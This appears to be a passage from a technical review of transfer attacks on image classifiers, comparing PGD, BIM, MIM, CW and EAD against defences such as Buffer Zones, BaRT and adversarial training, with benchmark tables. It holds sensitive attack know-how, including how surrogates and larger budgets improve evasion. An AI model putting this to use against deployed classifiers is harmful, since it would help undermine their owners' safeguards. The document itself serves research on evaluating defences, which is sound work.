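Sharma and Chen gave PGD and BIM that freedom in a test on the MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3. They generated adversarial examples from 1,000 test digits, using three undefended surrogates with the target's architecture. For PGD and BIM, they tried budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the smallest one that gave the highest success rate. For EAD, they set β to 0.01, the largest value they tried. The norms in the table are averages over successful adversarial examples.

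| Goal | Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | PGD | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.95 | 0.60 |
| Targeted | BIM | 75.1% | 144.5 | 7.41 | 0.92 |
| Targeted | CW, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.04 | 0.99 |
| Targeted | EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.18 | 1.00 |
| Targeted | EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.71 | 1.00 |
| Untargeted | PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Untargeted | BIM | 99.8% | 199.4 | 10.66 | 0.90 |
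| Untargeted | CW, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| Untargeted | EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Untargeted | EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

The most obvious objection is the size of the perturbations, which far exceed the 0.3 per pixel that the classifier was trained to withstand. The successful EAD images contain at least one pixel that changed almost completely from black to white or from white to black. The results therefore don't refute Mądry and colleagues' claim, which concerns changes of up to 0.3.

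Sharma and Chen reply that the L∞ norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an L∞ norm of 1, but the change is just a speck on a digit. EAD's untargeted perturbations at κ = 50 average 0.07 per pixel over the 784 pixels, compared with 0.35 for PGD. Sharma and Chen found the noise in PGD images obvious even at a budget of 0.3, where few of the images transferred. They based this on their own inspection of selected digits and did not test it with viewers.

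PGD's untargeted result deserves even less weight, because PGD reached 99.9% only with a budget of 0.8. With a budget of 0.5 or more, an attacker can erase the digit by turning every pixel mid-grey, so no classifier could be expected to classify images reliably at 0.8.

Training with a larger L∞ budget isn't an easy fix. When Sharma and Chen retrained the classifier with a budget of 0.4, its clean accuracy dropped from 98.16% to 11.35%, about what it would get by labeling every digit the same. Defending against EAD's sparse changes probably requires a different training method.

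The number of surrogates also matters. With a single surrogate, PGD's targeted success rate dropped to 41.2%, but its untargeted rate stayed at 99.7%. EAD at κ = 70 had a targeted success rate of 82.7% and an untargeted rate of 94.7%, so it kept its lead only in the targeted attack.

The L1 penalty helps most when κ is low. With three surrogates and κ = 10, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the targeted success rate from 1.4% to 27.4%. At κ = 50, the rate was already 98.7% and hardly changed.

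### Why targeted attacks transfer less

When Liu and colleagues used a single surrogate on ImageNet, their untargeted images usually transferred but their targeted ones hardly ever did. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), this gap led them to attack several surrogates at once.

The simplest explanation is that a targeted attack requires the two models to agree on more, because the chosen class must outscore all the others. Suppose a targeted image has surrogate logits of 1 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 6 for "speed limit", the chosen label. On the target model, they might be 1.9, 3.0 and 2.5. The target model then misclassifies the stop sign as "yield" instead of "speed limit", so the targeted attack fails. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, any of the 998 besides the correct and chosen ones could outscore the chosen one in this way.

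Tramèr and colleagues found that the edge of the correct class lies at a similar distance from an input in different models. Their measurements don't show that the same wrong class lies beyond that edge.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the distilled network, the transfer rate depended strongly on the chosen label. With CW at κ = 20, 92.9% of images transferred when aimed at the wrong label that required the smallest perturbation, compared with 44.4% for a random label and 2.4% for the hardest one. An untargeted attack can use the easiest label for each image, and it also succeeds if the target model returns some other wrong label. EAD's advantage over CW is greatest on the hardest labels, where its best rate over all values of κ is 87.0%, compared with 30.5% for CW.

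### Which comparisons are like for like?

The benchmark's comparison of FGSM, BIM and MIM is the only one that holds the images, surrogate, targets and L∞ budget fixed. In it, MIM transferred best, followed by FGSM and then BIM. The benchmark's table of gradient attacks omits PGD, but BIM is PGD without the random start, so the two should transfer similarly. Sharma and Chen's results broadly support this, with untargeted success rates of 99.9% for PGD and 99.8% for BIM when using three surrogates, although each attack had its own budget.

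CW and EAD can be compared because both papers used the same surrogates and the same number of iterations for them. They should be compared at a similar L2 norm rather than the same κ, because they make perturbations of different sizes at a given κ. At a similar L2 norm, EAD transfers better on MNIST, provided that large changes to single pixels are allowed.

How the two groups compare depends on the norm used to measure perturbation size. In Sharma and Chen's targeted test, EAD at κ = 30 beat PGD using perturbations with about a quarter of the L1 norm and less than two thirds of the L2 norm of PGD's, but a larger L∞ norm. None of these experiments compares MIM with CW or EAD. Mahmood and colleagues compared them on undefended networks and found that MIM did best, but the distance limit they used may have disadvantaged CW and EAD.

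## Do the attacks get past defences that transform inputs or combine models?

The attacks mostly get past these defences when the attacker runs FGSM, BIM, PGD or MIM on the surrogate, according to a study of nine defences by Mahmood and colleagues. CW and EAD images rarely fooled even the undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, only two of the nine defences, Buffer Zones and The Odds Are Odd, raised accuracy by 25 percentage points or more against any attack. On Fashion-MNIST, only Buffer Zones and Barrage of Random Transforms did. All nine defences date from 2018 or later. Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training to see how much each defence adds on its own.

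### How the nine defences work

Two of the defences transform the input at random, so the attacker can't predict what the network will see. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) draws several operations from ten groups, such as swirling, zooming, noise and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order with random strengths. The owner trains the network on images transformed this way. BaRT-4 applies four operations and BaRT-10 ten. Distribution Classifier (DistC) makes 50 or more copies of the image, shrinks each to a random size and pads it. A small second network then picks the label from the distribution of probabilities that the main network gives the copies.

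Two other defences try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. ComDefend uses one network to compress each pixel from 24 bits to 12, adds a little noise, and uses a second network to reconstruct the image. Feature Distillation (FD) is a modified form of JPEG compression that rounds image frequencies finely if the classifier relies on them and coarsely otherwise. The coarse rounding is meant to remove the perturbation.

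Ensemble Diversity (ADP) averages the predictions of three networks. A penalty during training makes the networks assign different probabilities to the wrong classes while still predicting the correct one, so an image that moves one network towards "deer" may move another towards "truck". Error Correcting Output Codes (ECOC) gives each class a codeword of 32 values. Four small networks predict these values, and the image gets the class whose codeword fits best. The codewords differ in many places, so the attacker has to change many predicted values at once.

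k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) changes the network's activation function. In each layer, only the k largest values pass through and the rest become zero. A tiny change in the input can change which values pass, and this makes the gradient useless to a white-box attacker.

The remaining two defences can flag an input as adversarial. The Odds Are Odd (Odds) tests how the logits react to random noise, using 256 noisy copies of each image. Buffer Zones requires several networks with secret, fixed transformations to agree. BUZz-2 uses two networks and BUZz-8 uses eight.

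### How much each defence gained

Mahmood and colleagues score each defence by its gain, the defended classifier's accuracy minus the undefended one's under the same attack. For example, MIM left the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 25.9% accuracy and BUZz-8 with 92.6%, a gain of 66.7 points. If a defence raises an alarm, that counts as a correct answer. The adaptive attack uses a separate surrogate for each target, so the defended and undefended classifiers face the same attack procedure but not the same images.

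The first table gives the gains on CIFAR-10 for untargeted adaptive attacks by an attacker who has all the training data. Figures are in percentage points, except in the last row, which gives the undefended network's accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how the defence changes clean accuracy.

| Defence | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MIM | CW | EAD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
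| BUZz-8 | 62.8 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | −17.1 |
| BUZz-2 | 47.3 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −7.7 |
| Odds | 31.2 | 27.7 | 29.9 | 31.9 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −21.4 |
| BaRT-4 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 18.4 | −18.3 | −19.9 | −17.7 |
| BaRT-10 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 12.3 | −40.5 | −40.4 | −44.1 |
| FD | 10.5 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 13.8 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −21.5 |
| ComDefend | 13.3 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 8.4 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −4.3 |
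| DistC | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −3.1 | −9.6 |
| ECOC | 9.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 | −3.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −3.7 |
| ADP | −0.2 | −16.3 | −14.8 | −11.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| k-WTA | −1.5 | −15.7 | −13.8 | −12.4 | −2.9 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Undefended network | 33.4% | 38.7% | 37.4% | 25.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 92.8% |

MIM fooled each of these targets more often than the other five attacks did, though for BaRT-10 the comparison with CW and EAD is less clear because the defence makes errors of its own. The ADP and k-WTA defences did worse than no defence.

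The same attacks on Fashion-MNIST gave these gains:

| Defence | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MIM | CW | EAD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | 67.2 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 80.9 | 3.9 | 6.1 | −15.8 |
| BUZz-2 | 46.2 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 | −8.2 |
| BaRT-6 | 13.6 | 31.4 | 29.3 | 30.6 | −23.7 | −21.3 | −15.4 |
| BaRT-1 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 22.8 | −10.0 | −6.2 | −3.2 |
| ComDefend | −2.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.4 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
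| ECOC | −8.1 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 7.4 | −8.3 | −7.6 | −1.4 |
| Odds | −1.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | −1.7 | −0.2 | −18.1 |
| ADP | −9.3 | −3.8 | −2.9 | −0.7 | −2.7 | −3.0 | +1.3 |
| DistC | −4.7 | −3.5 | −2.9 | −1.1 | −3.4 | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| FD | −15.8 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −4.3 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| k-WTA | −13.8 | −4.5 | −4.0 | −4.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 | −0.5 |
| Undefended network | 23.4% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 93.6% |

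A defence can gain more than 25 points and still fail often. BaRT-6 gained 30.6 points against MIM, but MIM fooled it 58% of the time. MIM fooled Odds on CIFAR-10 42% of the time.

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that no defence offers a large gain without reducing clean accuracy. BaRT-1, which applies a single random operation, comes fairly close on Fashion-MNIST, where it loses about 3 points of clean accuracy and gains 26 points against BIM.

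Targeted attacks were harder than untargeted ones, as on undefended networks. Even with MIM, the undefended CIFAR-10 network gave only 22.3% of targeted images the attacker's chosen label, so no defence could have improved on it by 25 points. On Fashion-MNIST the share was 54%, which BUZz-8 cut to 0.5% and BaRT-6 to about 14%.

### How strong were the attacks?

Mahmood and colleagues give no perturbation budgets for these tests in the nine-defence study, but they say they strictly follow the set-up of their earlier paper on Buffer Zones. There they list an ε of 0.05 for FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST. Pixel values span a range of 1, so these are about 13 and 38 grey levels.

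The paper lists ten iterations and an ε of 0.005 or 0.015 for BIM, PGD and MIM. The 0.005 is probably the size of each step, although the paper's formulas divide ε by the number of iterations. Ten steps of 0.005 add up to 0.05, the same budget as FGSM, whereas a total budget of 0.005 would be little more than one grey level. MIM also did more damage than FGSM, which would be surprising with a tenth of the budget, and PGD's random start has a radius of 0.031, which is larger than a total budget of 0.005 would allow.

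If this reading is right, the CIFAR-10 attacks changed pixels by up to 13 levels, compared with the 8 that Mądry and colleagues allowed. A defence that fails at 13 levels might do better at 8, and testing at a single budget can't show whether it does. Dong, Fu and colleagues address this in their benchmark with robustness curves, which plot accuracy against perturbation size. However, they tested only one of the nine defences, ADP, and their transfer attacks were not adaptive.

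The Buffer Zones paper uses 1,000 images per attack, and the nine-defence study gives its results to three decimals, which is consistent with the same number. With 1,000 images, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone, so gains and losses of less than 4 points, including nearly all of DistC's, may be due to chance. Retraining the surrogate would add further variation. For instance, both papers attack BUZz-2 on CIFAR-10, but the best attack succeeds 32% of the time in one and about 25% in the other.

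### Why CW and EAD look so weak

The undefended CIFAR-10 network still classified 98.6% of the CW images correctly. Mahmood and colleagues list 1,000 iterations and a binary search for c, but they don't list the confidence parameter κ. If κ was 0, the weak transfer is consistent with Chen and colleagues' results, and it is little evidence of how well these attacks could work against the nine defences if κ were raised.

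The CW column is still useful because it shows what each defence does to images that are almost harmless. BaRT-10's loss of 40.5 points under CW is close to the 44.1 points it loses on clean images, so the attack itself contributes very little.

The column also helps show which images the researchers counted. In the Buffer Zones paper, they attack the first 1,000 test images that the target classifies correctly, so its existing mistakes can't count as successful attacks. In the nine-defence study, they seem to have done this for the adaptive attacks but not for the pure ones. FD has a clean accuracy of 71.3%, but in the adaptive run it classified 96.6% of the CW images correctly, which is only possible if most of its ordinary mistakes were excluded. In the pure run it classified 67.5% correctly, slightly less than its clean accuracy. The other defences without an alarm show the same pattern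 on CIFAR-10, although it is less clear for BaRT, whose randomness means that it may classify an image correctly on one draw and incorrectly on the next.

This makes the pure attack look stronger than it was, and it affects some defences much more than others. Under MIM, FD's accuracy in the pure attack was 39.4% of all images, which is about 55% of the images that FD classifies correctly to begin with. The comparable figure for the adaptive attack, which had access to the target, was 39.7%, so the adaptive attack was clearly stronger.

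### What the adaptive attacker gains

The undefended CIFAR-10 network gives a cleaner comparison, since it misclassifies only about 7% of ordinary images. The pure MIM attack fooled it in 61.6% of cases and the adaptive one in 74.1%. The adaptive attack probably did better because its training set had several hundred thousand more labelled copies, rather than because it used the target's labels. An undefended network's predictions on its own training data should hardly differ from the original labels, so the attacker learns little by replacing them.

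Against k-WTA, MIM's success rate rose further, from 61.5% to 86.5%, and against ADP it rose from 61.5% to 85.3%. A surrogate can learn everything these two defences do from labels.

BUZz-8 is the exception. Querying it seems to have made MIM less effective, since the attack succeeded in 10.8% of cases without queries and 7.4% with them. The 10.8% covers all images, including those that BUZz-8 flags even when unaltered. Among images it originally classifies correctly, the success rate without queries could be as high as 14%.

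### How much training data does the attacker need?

Mahmood and colleagues also gave the adaptive attacker 1%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data. They report gains over the undefended network's accuracy. To make the results easier to interpret, the table shows total accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted MIM, with the undefended network's accuracy added back.

| Target | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
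|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79.3% | 59.7% | 42.6% | 39.2% | 25.9% |
| BUZz-8 | 99.3% | 97.1% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| BUZz-2 | 89.6% | 82.8% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 75.2% |
| Odds | 89.7% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| BaRT-4 | 73.3% | 52.5% | 46.2% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| FD | 75.7% | 45.1% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 39.7% |
| ComDefend | 90.2% | 67.5% | 35.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| DistC | 80.0% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 27.0% | 24.9% |
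| ECOC | 93.3% | 41.4% | 28.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| ADP | 73.1% | 41.2% | 22.7% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| k-WTA | 77.5% | 33.9% | 18.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |

With 1% of the data (500 images), the attack is weak against almost every target. Half the data is enough for most of the effect on the defended targets.

The last two columns are odd because the undefended network's accuracy drops by 13 points between 75% and 100% of the data, while no defended target in the table changes by more than 3. Every defence's gain therefore jumps. FD's gain rises from 0.7 points to 13.8 while its own accuracy stays the same, and Odds's rises from 19.6 to 31.9 while its accuracy falls slightly. Odds passes the 25-point mark against MIM only because the undefended network did worse.

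There is only one figure for each amount of data, so it is hard to tell which of the undefended results is typical. Four defences (DistC, ECOC, ADP and k-WTA) fall below the undefended network at 25%, 50% and 75%, often by a wide margin. The surrogates of the undefended network may have happened to be poor in those runs. If so, the defences did better than their gains suggest, and the result at 100% is more reliable. Repeated runs would settle this, but BUZz-8 is so far ahead that its result holds either way.

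On Fashion-MNIST the attacker needs less. The undefended network's accuracy under MIM falls from 47.5% with 1% of the data to 13.5% with 25%, and then stays between 10% and 12%. (One row of the Fashion-MNIST results looks faulty. It gives k-WTA a clean accuracy of about 8% in the 25% run, when all the other runs have 93%.)

### Do the explanations hold up?

Mahmood and colleagues argue that BaRT's transformations have to suit the dataset, because on CIFAR-10 they damage the images so much that clean accuracy collapses. The results support this. The next table compares BaRT's accuracy on CW images, which are nearly harmless, with its accuracy on MIM images, again for CIFAR-10 and an attacker with all the data. The last column divides the MIM accuracy by the CW accuracy.

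| Target | CW images | MIM images | Share that survives MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.6% | 25.9% | 26% |
| BaRT-1 | 91.7% | 39.8% | 43% |
| BaRT-4 | 80.3% | 44.3% | 55% |
| BaRT-7 | 70.4% | 42.6% | 61% |
| BaRT-10 | 58.1% | 38.2% | 66% |

Each added operation weakens the perturbation but also causes mistakes, and beyond four operations these outweigh the benefit. BaRT was originally tested only on ImageNet, whose images are much larger. A swirl or a zoom that leaves a 224-pixel photograph recognizable may ruin a 32-pixel one, so BaRT might do better on ImageNet. On the other hand, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new random draw each time, which the tables don't account for.

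FD's designers had tested it against a surrogate too, but without queries to the target. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that this may be why it did so much worse in their adaptive tests. But their pure attack makes no queries either, and FD gained only 1.0 point against pure MIM on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on Fashion-MNIST. A likelier reason is again the size of the images. FD was also designed for ImageNet, and Mahmood and colleagues had to find new rounding steps for the small images. They tried 100 combinations on each dataset, using FGSM images. Even the best combination for Fashion-MNIST, which they chose, had an accuracy of only 9% on those images.

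Mahmood and colleagues attribute k-WTA's poor result on CIFAR-10 to its clean accuracy, which is 5 points lower than the undefended network's because they built the two with different software. But the adaptive runs apparently leave out images that the target misclassifies even without an attack. In the pure attack, which includes those images, k-WTA does as well as the undefended network. It does worse only when the attacker copies the target's labels. The same is true of ADP, whose result the researchers say they cannot adequately explain. Both networks may be easier to imitate than the undefended one, or the undefended baseline may be inaccurate, as the data experiment suggests.

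DistC keeps the convolutional layers of the undefended network and retrains only the last step. Mahmood and colleagues think this is why it fails in the same way, which is plausible. However, retraining everything is not enough by itself, since ADP, ECOC and k-WTA do that and gain little or nothing.

Mahmood and colleagues partly attribute the success of Buffer Zones and Odds to the attacker losing the training images that the defence flags. This loss can explain why queries don't help against BUZz-8. It can't be the main reason BUZz-8 works, because the pure attacker trains on the full original data, loses no images, and still fails about nine times out of ten. Odds also gained 23.3 points against the pure MIM attack on CIFAR-10.

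Odds barely works on Fashion-MNIST, apparently because its test for adversarial images fails there. The defender can adjust how readily the test flags an image. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 99.3% depending on this setting. On Fashion-MNIST, it stayed at about 79% for every setting that Mahmood and colleagues tried, so the test was probably not separating clean images from adversarial ones at all.

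### What makes Buffer Zones work?

Three of the nine-defence study's four authors also designed Buffer Zones, the defence that came out best, and the study takes its attack set-up from their paper on it. That is a reason to check what the attacker was not allowed to try, but not to dismiss the result.

On CIFAR-10, each Buffer Zones network resizes the image to a different size, from the original 32 pixels to 104, and adds a fixed random offset to 35% of the pixels. The designers argue that each network then receives a different perturbation. For CIFAR-10, only the resizing changes the perturbation, because adding an offset b to the altered image x + δ gives x + b + δ, which leaves the perturbation δ intact. The offsets may still help indirectly, because networks trained on different images learn somewhat different decision boundaries.

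The Buffer Zones paper tests simpler defences that show which component matters. The success rates below are for the best untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 by an adaptive attacker who has all the training data.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network, random resizing and padding | 82% | 73% |
| One network, majority vote over nearby images | 92% | 61% |
| One network, secret transformation | 90% | 56% |
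| Two networks of different types, no transformation | 86% | 37% |
| BUZz-2 | 85% | 32% |
| BUZz with four networks | 81% | 14% |
| BUZz-8 | 76% | 7% |
| One ordinary network, rejects below 95% confidence | 86% | 23% |
| One ordinary network, rejects below 99% confidence | 79% | 11% |

With the secret transformation alone, attacks succeed 56% of the time. The defence improves much more when it can reject images. An ordinary network that rejects every image it classifies with less than 99% confidence does almost as well as eight networks with secret transformations, and it has higher clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the threshold gave only limited protection, and the transformations helped more.

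A defence that rejects uncertain images stops attacks that only just cross the decision boundary, but an attacker who knows this can push images further past it. Mahmood and colleagues concede that an attacker facing a single network with a threshold could concentrate on images that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. CW and EAD produce such images when κ is high, but the listed settings do not include κ.

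They also did not try surrogates that resemble Buffer Zones more closely. Their attacker trains one plain network, though Liu and colleagues had found that images made on several networks transfer much better. An attacker could train several surrogates on resized images and look for perturbations that fool them all. The designers reply that there are far too many possible transformations to cover, and that the defence would stay secure even if the attacker knew them. They leave an attack with a few representative transformations to future work. The 7% is therefore the success rate of a fairly generic attack, and a better-suited one could well succeed more often.

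### When is the loss of clean accuracy worth it?

A defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images and helps only on adversarial ones. In the Buffer Zones paper, Mahmood and colleagues account for both effects by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack. On CIFAR-10 under adaptive MIM, the undefended network classifies 0.928 × 0.259, or 24%, of all images correctly. BUZz-8 gets 70%, BUZz-2 64% and Odds 41%. BaRT-10 gets about 19%, less than the undefended network, although its gain in the first table is 12.3 points.

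These figures assume that every image is adversarial. If only some are, a defence improves overall results only when the adversarial share is above a certain threshold. For BUZz-8, which loses 17 points on ordinary images and gains 46 on adversarial ones, the threshold is about 27%. It is about 16% for BUZz-2 and about 55% for Odds. A photo-sorting service would not receive that many adversarial images. But the owner of a system where one adversarial image can do great harm would give more weight to missed attacks, and might accept many false alarms to prevent one.

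## Do the attacks get past adversarially trained models?

Adversarial images made on an undefended surrogate rarely fool an adversarially trained target. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, MIM fools an undefended ResNet-50 57.77% of the time and an adversarially trained one only 1.68% of the time. An attacker who uses an adversarially trained surrogate does several times better against defended targets, but still fails about nine times out of ten. These results are for attacks with an L∞ limit, whereas EAD succeeded against an adversarially trained digit classifier without one.

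### Training on the worst image within the budget

Mądry and colleagues train a classifier to minimise the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. With θ for the weights and E for the average over training images and their labels, they look for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the white-box attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate:

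1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image, using the classifier's current weights and a new random starting point.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, and go on to the next batch.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although PGD would have found slightly different images with different weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth loss functions. Suppose an image had only three permitted versions, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A very small change in the weights alters the maximum by exactly as much as it alters the loss of the 0.9 version, because that version is still the worst. Adversarial training doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the network's loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss on adversarial images still fell steadily during training.

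On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues train with seven PGD steps per image, so each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one. PGD training also needs a large enough network. Very small convolutional networks that could learn to classify digits in ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. Training with one-step FGSM takes less computation, but it gave no protection against PGD at large perturbation budgets.

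In principle, the objective also covers transfer attacks, because the inner maximum is taken over all images x + δ within the budget, including transferred ones. If that maximum is low, no surrogate can produce an image within the budget that has a high loss. But PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness, not proof.

### Early results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table shows the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017. The copies have the same architecture as the target but come from separate training runs.

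| Dataset and budget | Clean images | White-box PGD | PGD on an adversarially trained copy | PGD on an undefended copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 95.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 64.2% | 86.0% |

On CIFAR-10, transfer attacks worked much better when the surrogate was adversarially trained. Seven-step PGD images from the undefended copy lowered the target's accuracy by 1.3 points, while those from the adversarially trained copy lowered it by 23.1. The larger drop is about 60% of the 37.3 points lost to white-box PGD with seven steps (the 45.8% in the table is for 20 steps). Both copies had the target's exact architecture, which favours the attacker.

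Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with the CW loss instead of cross-entropy. These images transferred less well, and the CIFAR-10 target was 78.7% accurate on those made using the adversarially trained copy. This does not test the CW attack itself, which has no L∞ limit.

The defence lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 95.2% that the same wide network reached with ordinary training. The researchers called the white-box result "still far from satisfactory". Later defences have improved on it, and more recent tests use ImageNet.

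### Undefended surrogates on ImageNet

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) object that researchers usually test new transfer attacks on weak targets with large perturbation budgets. Their benchmark, last revised in February 2026, uses 5,000 ImageNet validation images and a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 common in transfer research. Most of the attacks use an undefended WideResNet-50-2 to generate the altered images. An attack succeeds if the target labels the altered image differently from the original, so the target's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

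The first two targets were an undefended ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The table gives attack success rates for MIM and six other methods at two budgets.

| Attack | Undefended, 4/255 | Defended, 4/255 | Undefended, 16/255 | Defended, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 57.77% | 1.53% | 88.79% | 10.52% |
| TIM | 43.59% | 2.30% | 83.53% | 15.61% |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.00% | 1.85% | 96.94% | 13.21% |
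| Admix | 77.90% | 2.54% | 98.28% | 14.24% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 1.33% | 99.66% | 15.16% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 99.56% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 99.84% | 32.67% |

VNI-FGSM combines the look-ahead step of NI-FGSM with the neighbourhood sampling of VMI-FGSM. Admix blends other photographs into the image before computing gradients. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and uses the series of networks this produces as surrogates. BASES and TREMBA also query the target. BASES uses the target's outputs to reweight ten surrogates, and TREMBA uses them to search among perturbations from a generator network.

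The paper's success rates against the defended ResNet-50 vary slightly between tests. MIM reaches 1.68% in the comparison of defended models and 1.53% in the test of different budgets. LGV varies more, with 2.92% in the first and 1.33% in the second. Either way, attacks whose success rates differ by up to 46 points on the undefended target all succeed less than 4% of the time on the defended one.

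A larger perturbation budget helps the attacker, but even at 16/255 MIM fools the defended network only 10.52% of the time, and using five times as many steps raises that only to 12.67%. Querying the defended model helps more than improving the gradients. Square, a score-based attack that changes random square patches and needs no surrogate, fooled the defended ResNet-50 in 16.05% of cases at 4/255 with up to 1,000 queries per image.

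The benchmark includes only one of this report's five attacks, MIM. BASES uses a CW loss, but within an L∞ limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about sparse perturbations like those of EAD, which L∞ training isn't designed to resist.

### Nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard

Djilani and colleagues then repeated the transfer attacks on nine defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed series of strong attacks that has full access to the model and needs no tuning. The next table shows attack success rates at 4/255. "Extended" adversarial training adds large-scale pre-training, heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), regularisation and weight averaging.

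| Rank | Model | Defence | AutoAttack | MIM | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | extended adversarial training | 25.98% | 0.56% | 1.26% |
| 2 | ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L | ensemble of a standard and a robust model | 25.48% | 2.03% | 4.77% |
| 3 | ConvNeXt-L | extended adversarial training | 25.95% | 0.49% | 1.16% |
| 5 | Swin-B | extended adversarial training | 27.14% | 0.37% | 0.96% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-B | extended adversarial training | 28.01% | 0.63% | 1.38% |
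| 12 | ViT-S + ConvStem | adversarial training, convolutional first layers | 34.76% | 0.89% | 1.55% |
| 17 | WideResNet-50-2 | adversarial training | 42.87% | 1.34% | 2.35% |
| 18 | ResNet-50 | adversarial training | 43.84% | 1.68% | 2.83% |
| 21 | ResNet-18 | adversarial training | 50.53% | 1.28% | 2.36% |

When comparing different types of defence, models that resist AutoAttack better mostly resist transferred images better too. This pattern doesn't hold among models with the same type of defence. ResNet-18 is the most vulnerable of the nine models to AutoAttack, yet MIM fools it slightly less often than it fools ResNet-50. Among the four models with extended adversarial training, the larger versions do better against AutoAttack but not against MIM.

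Such small differences could be due to chance. With 5,000 images, a success rate of 1.5% has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. The benchmark's standard deviation of zero for MIM doesn't measure this sampling error, because it comes from repeating a deterministic attack on the same images.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that extensive data augmentation is the best defence against transferred images. But the top models also differ from the plain ones in architecture, size and pre-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation.

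The ensemble in second place is an exception. In the white-box setting, AutoAttack fools it less often than any other model in the table. But MIM's transfer success rate against it is about four times the rate against Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L, and higher than the rate against the plain adversarially trained networks. The ensemble combines the outputs of an adversarially trained model and a standard one to improve clean accuracy. Djilani and colleagues suggest that perturbations made on an undefended surrogate exploit the standard model.

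The exception is smaller at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, MIM fools the ensemble in 6.23% of cases, still more than the 3% to 4% for the other top models but well below the 10% to 12% for the three plain adversarially trained models.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

RobustBench publishes the weights of its models, so an attacker can download one and use it as a surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tested this with two networks of the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2, one undefended and the other adversarially trained. MIM had these success rates at 4/255:

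| Target | Undefended surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.62% | 15.96% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.98% | 12.44% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% | 9.67% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L | 2.00% | 7.59% |
| Swin-L | 0.51% | 8.94% |

The adversarially trained surrogate increased the attack success rate by about 6.4 percentage points, averaged over eleven attacks and the four defended targets, but reduced it by about 35 points on the undefended ResNet-50.

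The ensemble is now the most resistant of the defended targets. This fits the explanation that its standard member was the weak point, because images made on an adversarially trained surrogate are much less effective against standard networks.

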